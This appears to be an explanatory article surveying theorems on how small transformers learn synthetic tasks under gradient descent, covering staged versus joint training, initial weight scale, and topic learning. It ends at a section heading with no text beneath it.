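# How transformers learn structured tasks under gradient descent: the theorems and their assumptions

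## The models, the tasks and the kinds of theorem

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and outputs a prediction, usually of the next token. Large language models are transformers with billions of weights. Training sets these weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers a measure of error. It is hard to explain why this produces useful weights in a large model trained on natural text, so theorists study much smaller transformers trained on artificial data, where proofs are possible. The tasks include grouping words by topic, storing facts, picking out the relevant tokens, copying from earlier in the text, fitting a line to examples in the prompt, and computing in several steps.

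These theorems concern what transformers learn under gradient descent, whereas the study of expressivity concerns what a transformer could compute with hand-chosen weights. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, by Li, Li and Risteski (2023), explains that expressivity results are not enough because training is not guaranteed to find a hand-built solution. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still lists connecting expressivity results to real trained models as a central challenge.

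### One attention layer

The architecture comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each token has a token embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that represents it inside the model. Attention on its own is blind to word order, so the model adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on where the token stands. Write $x_t$ for the sum at position $t$. An attention head multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

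$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t.$$

The dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $s$ is a score for how relevant position $s$ is to position $t$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp\!\big(k_s^\top q_t/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\!\big(k_r^\top q_t/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}.$$

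The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask, which keeps later tokens out of the average. $d_k$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. If their coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, a large $d_k$ would push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish.

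A full layer runs several heads side by side (eight in the original transformer, each with $d_k = 64$, in a model with $d = 512$) and combines their outputs with a projection matrix. A residual connection adds the layer's input to this combined output, and layer normalisation rescales the result. Then a feed-forward network, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, acts on each position separately, with its own residual connection and normalisation. After the last layer, a readout matrix produces one number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

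### What the proofs strip away

Few proofs handle all of that at once. The commonest simplification starts from the fact that the query and key matrices only ever appear as a product:

$$k_s^\top q_t = x_s^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t = x_s^\top W x_t.$$

Many proofs train $W$, the key-query matrix, as a single matrix of free weights and absorb the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ into it. In a one-layer model the value, projection and readout matrices also act one after another, so they collapse into a single matrix $U$ of output weights. With one head, and with a prediction only at the last position $T$, what remains is

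$$f(X) = U \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s x_s, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(X^\top W x_T\big),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Now there are two groups of weights. $W$ sets where the attention goes and $U$ sets what the model makes of it, and the difficulty of most proofs lies in how the two learn together. The reduction can go further still. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) ask a transformer whether a word contains a certain letter. Their query comes from one fixed extra token, so each letter needs only an attention score and an output weight, and an alphabet of $d$ letters leaves $2d$ numbers to train.

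Merging $W_K$ and $W_Q$ into a single matrix $W$ has little effect on expressivity, though it removes a limit on rank. In the original transformer, the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ of one head is a $512 \times 512$ matrix of rank at most 64, whereas a free $W$ of that size can have any rank. Merging affects training more, because the gradient of each separate matrix contains the other. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions and finds that the choice determines whether in-context learning appears abruptly or improves progressively. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports a milder difference. The training dynamics are similar and the solutions nearly the same when data are plentiful, but separate matrices generalise better when data are scarce. A theorem about the merged matrix may therefore well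 describe the solution that training reaches, but it is a weaker guide to how training reaches it.

Dropping the feed-forward network removes the nonlinear computation that a layer performs at each position. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) omit this network and normalisation because they study abilities they attribute mainly to attention. They keep the residual connections, which let a later layer use the original tokens as well as the outputs of earlier heads. Residual connections matter less in a one-layer model, and Li and colleagues drop them. Dropping them may still slow convergence, because attention outputs without a residual connection can collapse towards low rank, according to *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025).

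The most drastic simplification is linear attention, which uses the scores as they are, without the softmax. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) goes all the way down: no softmax, one key-query matrix, and a value matrix fixed at the identity. In the notation above, with an average over $T$ positions, the output at the last position is then

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{s=1}^{T} \big(x_s^\top W x_T\big)\, x_s .$$

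Under softmax, a higher score for one token takes attention from all the others. Without softmax, each token's score acts independently and can be negative. The output is also linear in $W$, so fitting $W$ under a squared error is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the output weights are trainable too, the prediction contains products of two groups of weights. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that the prediction then equals the output of a two-layer fully connected network, which theorists had good tools for analyzing long before transformers.

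In *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) list other ways to avoid the softmax, such as replacing it with a function that acts on each score separately, or taking an infinite-width limit in which attention becomes uniform. They object that all these modifications narrow what the guarantees cover. They keep the softmax, though they too merge the key and query matrices.

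### Losses and gradient descent

A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. For a vector of predictions $\hat y$ and a correct answer $y$, the squared loss is $\|\hat y - y\|^2$, often with a factor of ½. For logits $z$ and a correct token $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v)},$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Language models train on cross-entropy, but a good many proofs use squared loss, and Li and colleagues explain why. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so the best logits need not be unique, and often they lie at infinity. The optimum of a squared loss usually has a finite formula.

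Averaging the loss over $n$ training examples gives the empirical loss, and averaging it over the whole distribution that the examples come from gives the population loss:

$$\hat L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(X_i), y_i\big), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(X), y\big),$$

with $\theta$ standing for all the weights. A trainer only ever has the empirical loss. The population loss is what one would like to be small, since it measures performance on new examples.

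Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the weights approach a smooth curve that obeys $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, which is called gradient flow. Proofs often use gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than sequences of discrete updates. Step $k$ of gradient descent corresponds roughly to time $t = \eta k$ in gradient flow.

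### Why the tasks are synthetic

Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on English text, so it is unclear how much a given model still has to learn. In a synthetic task, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data, and can use it to calculate the lowest possible loss and how far a model is from it. For example, if the next token is a fair coin toss, the lowest possible cross-entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

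The tasks also have well-defined right answers. Li and colleagues generate each document by drawing a few topics and then drawing words from them. Every word belongs to exactly one topic, so they can compare the learned weights with the true topics. Han and Ghoshdastidar choose the distribution of word lengths so that exactly half of the words contain the target letter, which means a model that ignores its input can do no better than chance.

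Synthetic tasks also have symmetries that make the proofs much simpler. In recall from the context, for example, the correct output after $a\,b \dots a$ is $b$. Musat and colleagues observe that relabelling the tokens consistently doesn't change the task, so $u\,v \dots u$ calls for $v$ by the same mechanism. If the data and the initial weights both treat all tokens alike, exact gradient descent on the population loss preserves that symmetry. Large blocks of weights then stay equal, and a proof can track a handful of numbers instead of whole matrices. Natural language lacks this symmetry because some words are more common than others.

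### What "provably learns" can mean

Papers use "provably learns" for claims of very different strength. A small invented task illustrates the differences. Ten cards lie in a row, each independently showing $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One card, in a random position, has a star, and the model must output the number on that card.

Give the model two weights. The attention weight $a$ is the score of the starred card, all other cards have score 0, and so the softmax puts a share $p = e^a/(e^a + 9)$ of the attention on the star. The output weight $b$ multiplies the resulting average of the card numbers. The nine other numbers are independent of the answer and average to zero, and the population squared loss comes to

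$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12 \left[ (bp - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}\, b^2 (1-p)^2 \right].$$

At $a = b = 0$ it equals 0.5. From weak to strong, the claims one might prove are these:

1. A solution exists in the weights. With $a = 5$ and $b = 1$ the loss is below 0.002. This is pure expressivity, and no training has taken place.

2. The optimum has a stated form. The loss approaches zero only if $a$ grows without bound and $b$ tends to 1, so anybody who finds a model with very low loss knows what its weights look like. Whether gradient descent ever gets there is still open.

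3. A few gradient steps reach it. At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is $-0.1$ in $b$ and zero in $a$. A step of size 10 therefore sets $b$ to 1 and leaves $a$ alone. At the new point the gradient is zero in $b$ and $-0.09$ in $a$, and a step of size 56 takes $a$ to about 5. Two steps are enough, with step sizes made to measure.

4. Staged training converges. Staged training trains one group of weights at a time and freezes the others. Freeze $a$ at 0 and train $b$: it settles at 1, with the loss at 0.45. Now freeze $b$ and train $a$: the loss falls whenever $a$ rises, so $a$ keeps growing and the loss goes to zero. The order belongs to the claim. Had $b$ been frozen at 0, the attention weight would have had no gradient at all, and with $b$ frozen at $-1$ the first step would have moved attention away from the star.

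5. Joint training converges. Joint training updates all weights at once, as practitioners do. The gradient of each weight now depends on the current value of the other, and the argument for frozen weights no longer applies. Two weights are still manageable. Under gradient flow from zero, $a$ only ever rises, $b$ stays bounded, and no finite pair $(a, b)$ has zero gradient, so the weights cannot come to rest short of the solution.

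6. The result also holds from finite data. All the claims so far concern the population loss. Suppose that the model can also weight cards by their place in the row, and that it trains on five sequences. With probability of about 5 per cent the seventh card matches the answer in all five. A model that always outputs the seventh card then has zero empirical loss, and it will be right on only 55 per cent of new sequences. A finite-data theorem must say how many sequences make such accidents rare.

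Few proofs cover joint training. Musat and colleagues write that most earlier theory trains one component at a time, and that the joint analyses before theirs covered one or two attention heads. Papers often test joint training by experiment instead. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) fixes the value matrix at its hand-built form in its main experiment and trains only the attention matrix. A further experiment trains both from random weights and reaches the same construction, with test accuracy close to 1. This is good evidence that fixing the matrix did no harm in this task, but it is not a proof about joint training.

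The list is not a strict ranking either, since a paper can be strong in one respect and weak in another. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) prove a finite-data result, a bound on the number of training examples needed to learn any program in a certain small programming language. But their learner draws random weights until one draw fits the training data perfectly, without using gradient descent. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) first show that a two-layer transformer can search a graph, and then that gradient flow finds such a solution. The second result concerns the relevant attention weights and a specially arranged set of training graphs. For any theorem of this kind, it is useful to check which weights are trained and on what data.

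### The recurring assumptions

Six assumptions are common. Orthogonal embeddings have zero inner product between different tokens, which is possible only if there are no more tokens than dimensions. They are usually one-hot vectors, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Large width or dimension means that the number of heads or neurons, or the embedding dimension $d$, exceeds some threshold or tends to infinity. Small steps are those below a stated bound, with gradient flow as the limit. With small or zero initial weights, all trainable matrices start at or near zero, so attention begins uniform or nearly uniform. With unlimited data, every update uses the exact gradient of the population loss. Staged training updates one group of weights at a time, with the step size for all others set to zero, and changes the group from stage to stage. Proofs usually combine several of these assumptions.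 For example, the attention analysis in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) starts three weight matrices at zero, assumes infinitely many samples, and follows the training in three phases.

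## Small initial weights and why attention starts to learn late

When a transformer starts training with all its weights near zero, the output weights usually learn before the attention weights change much. Many proofs rely on this order because it allows the two groups to be analysed one after the other. The letter-recognition model of Han and Ghoshdastidar, which has one score and one output weight per letter, is small enough to show where the order comes from.

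### The gradient of an attention score

Let $C_i$ be the number of times that letter $i$ occurs in a word $w$, $\alpha_i$ its attention score and $\beta_i$ its output weight. All copies of the letter together get the share of attention

$$\gamma_i = \frac{C_i\, e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j C_j\, e^{\alpha_j}}, \qquad\text{and the model outputs}\qquad f(w) = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1 .$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ if the word contains the target letter and $-1$ if it doesn't, and the loss is $\tfrac12 (f-y)^2$.

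The derivative of $f$ with respect to $\beta_i$ is simply $\gamma_i$. Every letter in the word therefore has a gradient for its output weight, whatever the attention is doing. The scores are different. Raising $\alpha_i$ increases $\gamma_i$ at the rate $\gamma_i(1-\gamma_i)$ and reduces every other $\gamma_j$ at the rate $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \beta_i \gamma_i (1-\gamma_i) - \sum_{j \ne i} \beta_j \gamma_i \gamma_j = \gamma_i\,(\beta_i - \bar\beta), \qquad \bar\beta = \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j .$$

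Here $\bar\beta$ is the attention-weighted mean of the output weights. The gradient of the loss is this expression times the error $f-y$. If all output weights are equal, each equals $\bar\beta$, so the gradient is zero for every word and every label. Moving attention from one letter to another then does not change the output, because both letters contribute the same amount.

Suppose the word is $a\,b$, the target is $a$, so $y = 1$, and both scores are 0, so each letter gets half the attention. With $\beta = (0,0)$, the model outputs $-1$ and the error is $-2$. The gradient of the loss is $-2 \times \tfrac12 = -1$ for each output weight and exactly 0 for each score. With $\beta = (1,0)$, the mean $\bar\beta$ is $\tfrac12$, the output is $-\tfrac12$ and the error is $-1.5$. The gradient is now $-1.5 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = -0.375$ for the score of $a$ and $+0.375$ for the score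 of $b$, so a step of gradient descent moves attention from $b$ to $a$.

Small random output weights would differ slightly, but this would help little because the attention gradient would be small and would favour whichever letters happen to have larger output weights, which may not include the target.

### Finding an unknown letter

Han and Ghoshdastidar turn this observation into theorems about which training procedures can work. The learner does not know which of the $d$ letters is the target. Word lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean $d-1$, so words can be arbitrarily long. A solution with population loss at most $\varepsilon$ exists. It gives the target an output weight of 2 and all other letters 0, and sets the target's score $\ln(4d/\varepsilon^2)$ above the others.

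Training the attention alone doesn't find such a solution for every target. Suppose the target is the letter with the lowest fixed output weight. If this weight is at least 1, the model accepts every word. If it is below 1 and the model correctly rejects some word, it also rejects the same word with the target inserted, because the new output averages two values below 1. This holds for any attention scores.

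Training the output weights alone fails when the target is the letter with the lowest fixed score. In a word longer than $d$ letters, a single copy of the target gets less than $1/d$ of the attention. An output weight of about $d$ could make up for this, but it would cause very large errors on words that contain only the target. Training the output weights is enough with $d$ heads, each fixed on a different letter, but not with fewer than some constant times $\sqrt d$ heads, at least when the norm of the output weights stays below $d^{1/4}$. Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether the theorem needs this limit on the norm.

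Theorists of feed-forward networks often take one gradient step on the first layer and then train the last layer to convergence. The analogous procedure for a transformer, which takes one attention step from uniform attention and then trains the output for any length of time, also fails for some target. To prove this, Han and Ghoshdastidar compute the gradient for the target's own score with each of the $d$ letters as the target. These $d$ gradients sum to zero, so for at least one target the step doesn't raise the target's score.

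These failure theorems concern the worst target, and their lower bounds on the loss are tiny. The bound for the attention-first procedure is 1/6912, whereas a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5. The theorems rule out arbitrarily low loss, but not a model that is right most of the time.

Putting an output step first solves the problem. With all weights at zero, the model outputs $-1$ for every word. This is already correct for words without the target, so only words with the target contribute to the gradient. In those words the target fills a share $2/d$ of the positions on average, about twice the share of any other letter. One output step of size $\eta_1$ therefore puts the target's output weight ahead of the others by $\eta_1/(d-1)$. Now the attention has a gradient that points to the target. It is small, because the lead is small, and the attention step has to be large to compensate.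 The theorem gives exact conditions:

1. one output step with $\eta_1 < (d-1)/2$;
2. one attention step of size more than $\dfrac{20(d-1)^2}{\eta_1}\ln\dfrac{8d}{\varepsilon}$;
3. at least $4d \ln(16d/\varepsilon)$ further output steps of size 1.

The population loss is then at most $\varepsilon$ for every target. With 50 letters, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta_1 = 20$, the attention step must exceed 25,000 and the last phase takes about 2,260 steps. These conditions are pessimistic, since an attention step of 1,000 on the same scale was enough in the experiments.

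The result also holds for finite data. On the order of $d \ln d$ words are enough for the first two phases, and on the order of $(\ln d)/\varepsilon$ fresh words are enough for the last. It is an open question whether fewer would do.

No theorem here covers joint training, but Han and Ghoshdastidar trained jointly with 50 letters and saw the same order, with the output weights separating first. The gap in attention between the target and the other letters reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. The target's output weight also overshot its final value before settling, which the staged analysis does not explain.

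The table compares the procedures on five more tasks. The OR task is to decide whether a word contains at least one of two unknown letters, and the AND task is to decide whether it contains both. In even pairs, the model must decide whether $ab$ and $ba$ together occur an even number of times in a string. The in-context task is to predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, with the first attention layer already in place. In single-location regression, one of ten tokens carries the answer. The last column gives test loss, and the others give test accuracy. All figures are means over 50 random starts.

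| Training | One letter | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context | Single location (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
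| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Output–attention–output matches joint training on every task except AND, where attention-only training does just as well. The AND model has four heads with random output weights, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads favour one of the targets by chance from the start, which would give their attention a useful gradient without an output step. If so, the order matters most for models with few heads. Starting AND from zero lowers accuracy further, to 0.68, because the four heads start identical, receive identical gradients and so stay identical. The even pairs task is a weaker exception, since under joint training the output leads only briefly and the attention finishes first.

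### Separate matrices and two stages of training

The letter model merges the query and key weights into scores and has no feed-forward network. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer with separate query, key and value matrices, followed by two feed-forward matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The model is trained by gradient flow for binary classification on any fixed dataset, and every initial weight is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\varepsilon$.

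For small $\varepsilon$ the attention is almost uniform, and the output is approximately $\bar x\, W_V W_1 W_2$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the token vectors, written as a row. This product has size $\varepsilon^3$. The first term that depends on the attention pattern also contains $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it has size $\varepsilon^5$. Differentiating with respect to a matrix removes one factor of $\varepsilon$, which leaves gradients of size $\varepsilon^2$ for the value and feed-forward weights and $\varepsilon^4$ for the query and key weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the query and key gradients are ten thousand times smaller than the others.

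In this first stage the model can only use the average of its tokens. The data enter the equations through a single direction $v$, the sum of all token vectors in positive examples minus the sum of those in negative examples. The gradient of each of the three growing matrices contains the other two, so growth in one speeds up growth in the others. Chen and Luo prove that in the simplified equations the product of the three matrices along $v$ becomes infinite in finite time, for almost every random start. In the actual network, the weights therefore leave the neighbourhood of zero after a time of order $1/\varepsilon$, and the approximation is then no longer accurate.

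The weights also line up as they grow. Chen and Luo call it condensation when all the weight vectors of a matrix end up pointing along one direction or exactly against it. They claim in their introduction that small initial weights guarantee condensation, but their theorem also requires that the weights of different neurons already agree in certain signs and have positive inner products with each other. They prove that this agreement persists once it occurs, but not that a random start leads to it. In their experiment on synthetic data, nearly all the sign conditions held within 200 steps.

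The account of the second stage depends on a bigger assumption. Chen and Luo suppose that the value and feed-forward weights almost come to rest while the query and key weights are still small. Then the latter obey

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = F\,W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = F^\top W_Q,$$

with a matrix $F$ that stays constant. Written out, $F$ contains each token's contribution to the output minus the average contribution in its sequence. This is the difference $\beta_i - \bar\beta$ from the letter model, and again the attention cannot start until the output weights treat tokens differently.

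Under these linear equations, each component of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ grows exponentially, at a rate set by a singular value of $F$. If the two largest singular values are 2 and 1, the faster component gains a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$ over the slower one in five units of time. If $F$ has a unique largest singular value, both matrices therefore approach rank one after rescaling to constant size. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse. It follows rigorously from the linear equations, but it is an assumption that training enters this stage.

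The experiments support the assumption. On synthetic data, the value and feed-forward weights changed first. The loss then reached a plateau, during which the query and key weights began to change and lost rank. A two-layer model without layer normalisation went through the same stages on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The synthetic runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, so they were not guaranteed to match gradient flow. In other tasks, Li and colleagues saw a similar order in the weight norms of their topic model, and in a staged analysis of induction heads cited by Han and Ghoshdastidar, the output matrix is also trained before the attention.

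### What the scale of the initial weights changes

Small initial weights make the early equations simple, but they can lead training to a bad solution. The clearest theorem concerns sequences of zeros and ones in which a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability $p$ and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability $q$. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on the current one. *Attention with Markov* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer can have a bad local minimum where it ignores the current symbol and predicts the overall frequencies. In *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) work out which initial weights lead training to this minimum.

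Their transformer uses the same vector for the embedding and the readout, a common practice known as weight tying. Because the trained weight matrices turned out to be nearly rank one in experiments, they reduce the model to two numbers, an embedding scale $e$ and a feed-forward weight $w$, plus a bias that always takes its best value. Changing the current symbol from 0 to 1 shifts the logit for a following 1 by $e^2(1 + 2w|w|)$, and at every global minimum

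$$e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|) = \ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

If $p + q > 1$, the symbols alternate more often than chance and the right-hand side is negative. For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ it is $-1.39$. But near $w = 0$ the left-hand side cannot be negative, since $e$ only appears squared. The closest the model can get is to shrink $e$ to zero, where the gradient vanishes. In this example it ends with a loss of 0.666, while the optimum is 0.619. If $p + q < 1$, the right-hand side is positive and $e$ grows to the correct value. Small Gaussian initial weights thus lead, with high probability, to a local minimum when $p + q > 1$ and to a global minimum when $p + q < 1$.

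Makkuva and colleagues find the exact boundary by showing that $e^2 - w^2 - \mathrm{sign}(w)\ln|w|$ stays constant during gradient flow. For $p + q > 1$, every start with $w \ge 0$ ends badly. So does a start with $w$ between $-1/\sqrt2$ and 0, if

$$|e| < \sqrt{w^2 - \ln(-w) - \tfrac12(1+\ln 2)} .$$

At $w = -0.1$, for instance, $|e|$ must exceed 1.21. Negative $w$ with a large enough $|e|$ works for any $p$ and $q$, which suggests a better way to initialise. In an experiment with the full one-layer model, again with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, training from standard initial weights (standard deviation 0.02) ended at the bad minimum. Training reached the optimal loss when the embedding entries were initialised to 0.5 and the two feed-forward matrices to constant values of 1 and $-1$.

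The theorem with exact regions omits attention because a model that needs only the current symbol does not need attention. A second theorem includes a linear form of attention and proves convergence to some point of zero gradient, but it does not establish which initial weights lead to which point. The trap also depends on weight tying, because the product of separate embedding and readout vectors could become negative.

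When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the scale of the initial weights can also influence which one training finds. The evidence is mostly experimental. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers to apply two operations in a row to a number $x$. The tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 were labeled correctly in training. The pair (3, 4) was labeled $x - 6$ instead of the correct $x - 10$, and the pair (4, 3) never appeared. For (4, 3), a model that composes the operations should output $x - 10$, and one that treats (4, 3) the same as (3, 4) should output $x - 6$.

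Zhang and colleagues drew the initial weights of a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs with standard deviation $d_{\text{in}}^{-\gamma}$. With 400 inputs, the usual $\gamma = 0.5$ gives 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.8$ gives about 0.008. Small initial weights favoured $x - 10$ and larger ones favoured $x - 6$. With still larger weights, deep models did badly even on pairs they had seen. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, showed a similar trend on this task over a narrower range of $\gamma$. For each setting of the simpler models, they tried nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each of the two answers, so the results show what training can reach at a given scale more than what it typically reaches. They hypothesize that small initial weights favour simple solutions, and that four separate operations are simpler than a table of pairs.

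Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) come closer to a theory in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*. Their dataset mixes addition problems, which follow a rule, with problems whose answers are random and can only be memorised. At $\gamma = 0.3$ the training losses on both parts fell at nearly the same rate, and the model did not generalise to unseen additions. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the loss on additions, including unseen ones, fell before the loss on the random answers.

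To explain this, Yao and colleagues analyse a simpler model without attention, which adds up the token embeddings and passes the sum through a feed-forward network. For very small weights, the embedding of token $s$ changes approximately as

$$\frac{d e_s}{dt} = r_s \left(P^s - \tfrac{1}{V}\mathbf 1\right) W_2^\top W_1^\top,$$

where $r_s$ is the frequency of the token, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $\mathbf 1$ a row of ones, and $P^s$ the distribution of correct answers over all sequences that contain $s$. Tokens that stand for adding different numbers have different answer distributions, so their embeddings soon separate. Tokens with random answers all have roughly the same distribution. Their embeddings move together, and at first the model cannot tell them apart.

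The formula is an approximation for a model with no attention layer, so it does not prove that transformers are biased towards learning rules over memorising. Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 from small initial weights on a mixture of PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions with worked reasoning, and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The loss fell much faster on PrOntoQA than on TinyStories. But PrOntoQA's sentences are far more formulaic, which could explain the difference without any bias towards reasoning.

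## Learning topics and word co-occurrence

Words about the same subject tend to occur in the same documents. A text that mentions Mozart is more likely to mention Beethoven than calculus, and a model that has learned this can guess missing words better. Li and colleagues find that a one-layer transformer can store such groups of words in both its token embeddings and its attention layer, and that each can compensate for the other.

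### A language made of topics

The artificial language has $T$ topics with $v$ words each, and no two topics share a word. Each document has $\tau$ different topics, chosen at random. Every position holds a word drawn uniformly at random from the $\tau v$ words in those topics, so word order carries no information. The theorems assume infinitely long documents, so each of these words makes up exactly $1/(\tau v)$ of the document. Li and colleagues note that their results depend crucially on topics having no words in common, whereas they assume equal word probabilities only to keep the formulas simple.

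The task is masked-word prediction, which Google used to train its early language model BERT. The trainer selects a fraction $p_m$ of the positions. It leaves the word at each selected position unchanged with probability $p_c$, replaces it with a random word with probability $p_r$, and otherwise replaces it with a mask token. The usual rates are $p_m = 0.15$ and $p_c = p_r = 0.1$. The model must predict the original word at each selected position, and the theorems use squared loss.

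In the first version, attention stays uniform, the value matrix is the identity, and only the embeddings train. The model uses weight tying, so its output depends on the matrix $E$ of inner products between all pairs of embeddings. At the optimum, the average entry of $E$ between a word and the words of its own topic exceeds its average entry with any other topic by

$$\frac{1}{v\,\big(1-(1-p_c)\,p_m\big)} .$$

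In the second version, the embeddings are fixed one-hot vectors, so the attention layer has to store the topics. Li and colleagues first train the value matrix $W_V$ under uniform attention, then freeze it and look for the best attention weights.

### Two topics of two words

Take the topics $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, with one topic per document. After masking at the usual rates, a document on the first topic consists of 43.6 per cent $a$, 43.6 per cent $b$, about 0.4 per cent each of $c$ and $d$, and 12 per cent mask tokens. The best prediction for a hidden word is ½ for $a$, ½ for $b$ and 0 for the others. Under uniform attention the model multiplies $W_V$ by the five shares, and the theorem gives

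$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.553 & 0.553 & -0.025 & -0.025\\ 0.553 & 0.553 & -0.025 & -0.025\\ -0.025 & -0.025 & 0.553 & 0.553\\ -0.025 & -0.025 & 0.553 & 0.553 \end{pmatrix}$$

for the four words, plus a weight of 0.144 from the mask token to each word. The output for $a$ is then $0.553 \times 0.8725 - 0.025 \times 0.0075 + 0.144 \times 0.12 = 0.5$, and the output for $c$ is 0. Each topic forms a block of equal entries.

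Other matrices predict equally well. One has 1.156 on the diagonal, a weight of $-0.036$ from the mask token to each word, and 0 everywhere else. It copies each word's share of the document and corrects for the masking, without ever grouping $a$ with $b$. This is enough because an infinitely long document already shows its own word frequencies. The theorem excludes this matrix by penalizing the sum of squared weights, then letting the penalty shrink to zero. That sum is 2.54 for the block matrix and 5.35 for the diagonal one, so even a tiny penalty selects the block matrix.

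The theorem on embeddings has no such penalty, and it fixes only averages that include a word's inner product with itself. It therefore allows different words of the same topic to have more similar embeddings than words of different topics, but does not require it. A diagonal $E$, for example, also satisfies the theorem, even though it makes different words of the same topic no more similar than words of different topics.

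### The best attention once the values are fixed

When a document has several topics, uniform attention produces the same prediction at every position, a mixture of all the document's topics. The model can do better at a selected position that still shows its original word, since that word reveals the topic. But a random replacement looks like an original word and suggests the wrong topic.

For the second stage, Li and colleagues assume that attention takes only three values: one for other copies of the same word, one for different words of the same topic, and one for words of other topics. Let $r$ be the average attention to a word of the same topic, divided by the attention to a word of another topic. With $W_V$ frozen at the block solution, and with $T$ and $\tau$ tending to infinity while $\tau/T$ tends to zero, the optimum satisfies

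$$\lambda_1(\tau - 1) < r < \lambda_2 T .$$

At the usual masking rates, $\lambda_1 \approx 0.58$ and $\lambda_2 \approx 5{,}900$. With 20 topics per document out of 100, the formula would put $r$ between 11 and about 590,000. This range implies that same-topic words should get more attention, but it barely limits how much more.

Both limits are intuitive. If $r$ is much smaller than $\tau$, the other topics in the document outweigh the topic of the visible word. If $r$ is much larger than $T$, random replacements cause problems. They mostly come from topics that the document doesn't contain, so the only other words in the document that share their topic are also random replacements. These are so rare that they matter only when the preference for the same topic is extreme.

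A companion theorem shows that if the first stage instead ends at a diagonal value matrix, the best attention strongly favours other copies of the same word, but not different words of the same topic.

Each of these theorems describes the optimum of one stage with everything else held fixed. The first stage of the one-hot version is a convex problem, so gradient descent with a suitable step size can find its optimum. There is no convergence proof for the attention stage, and no theorem covers joint training.

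### Joint training and trained language models

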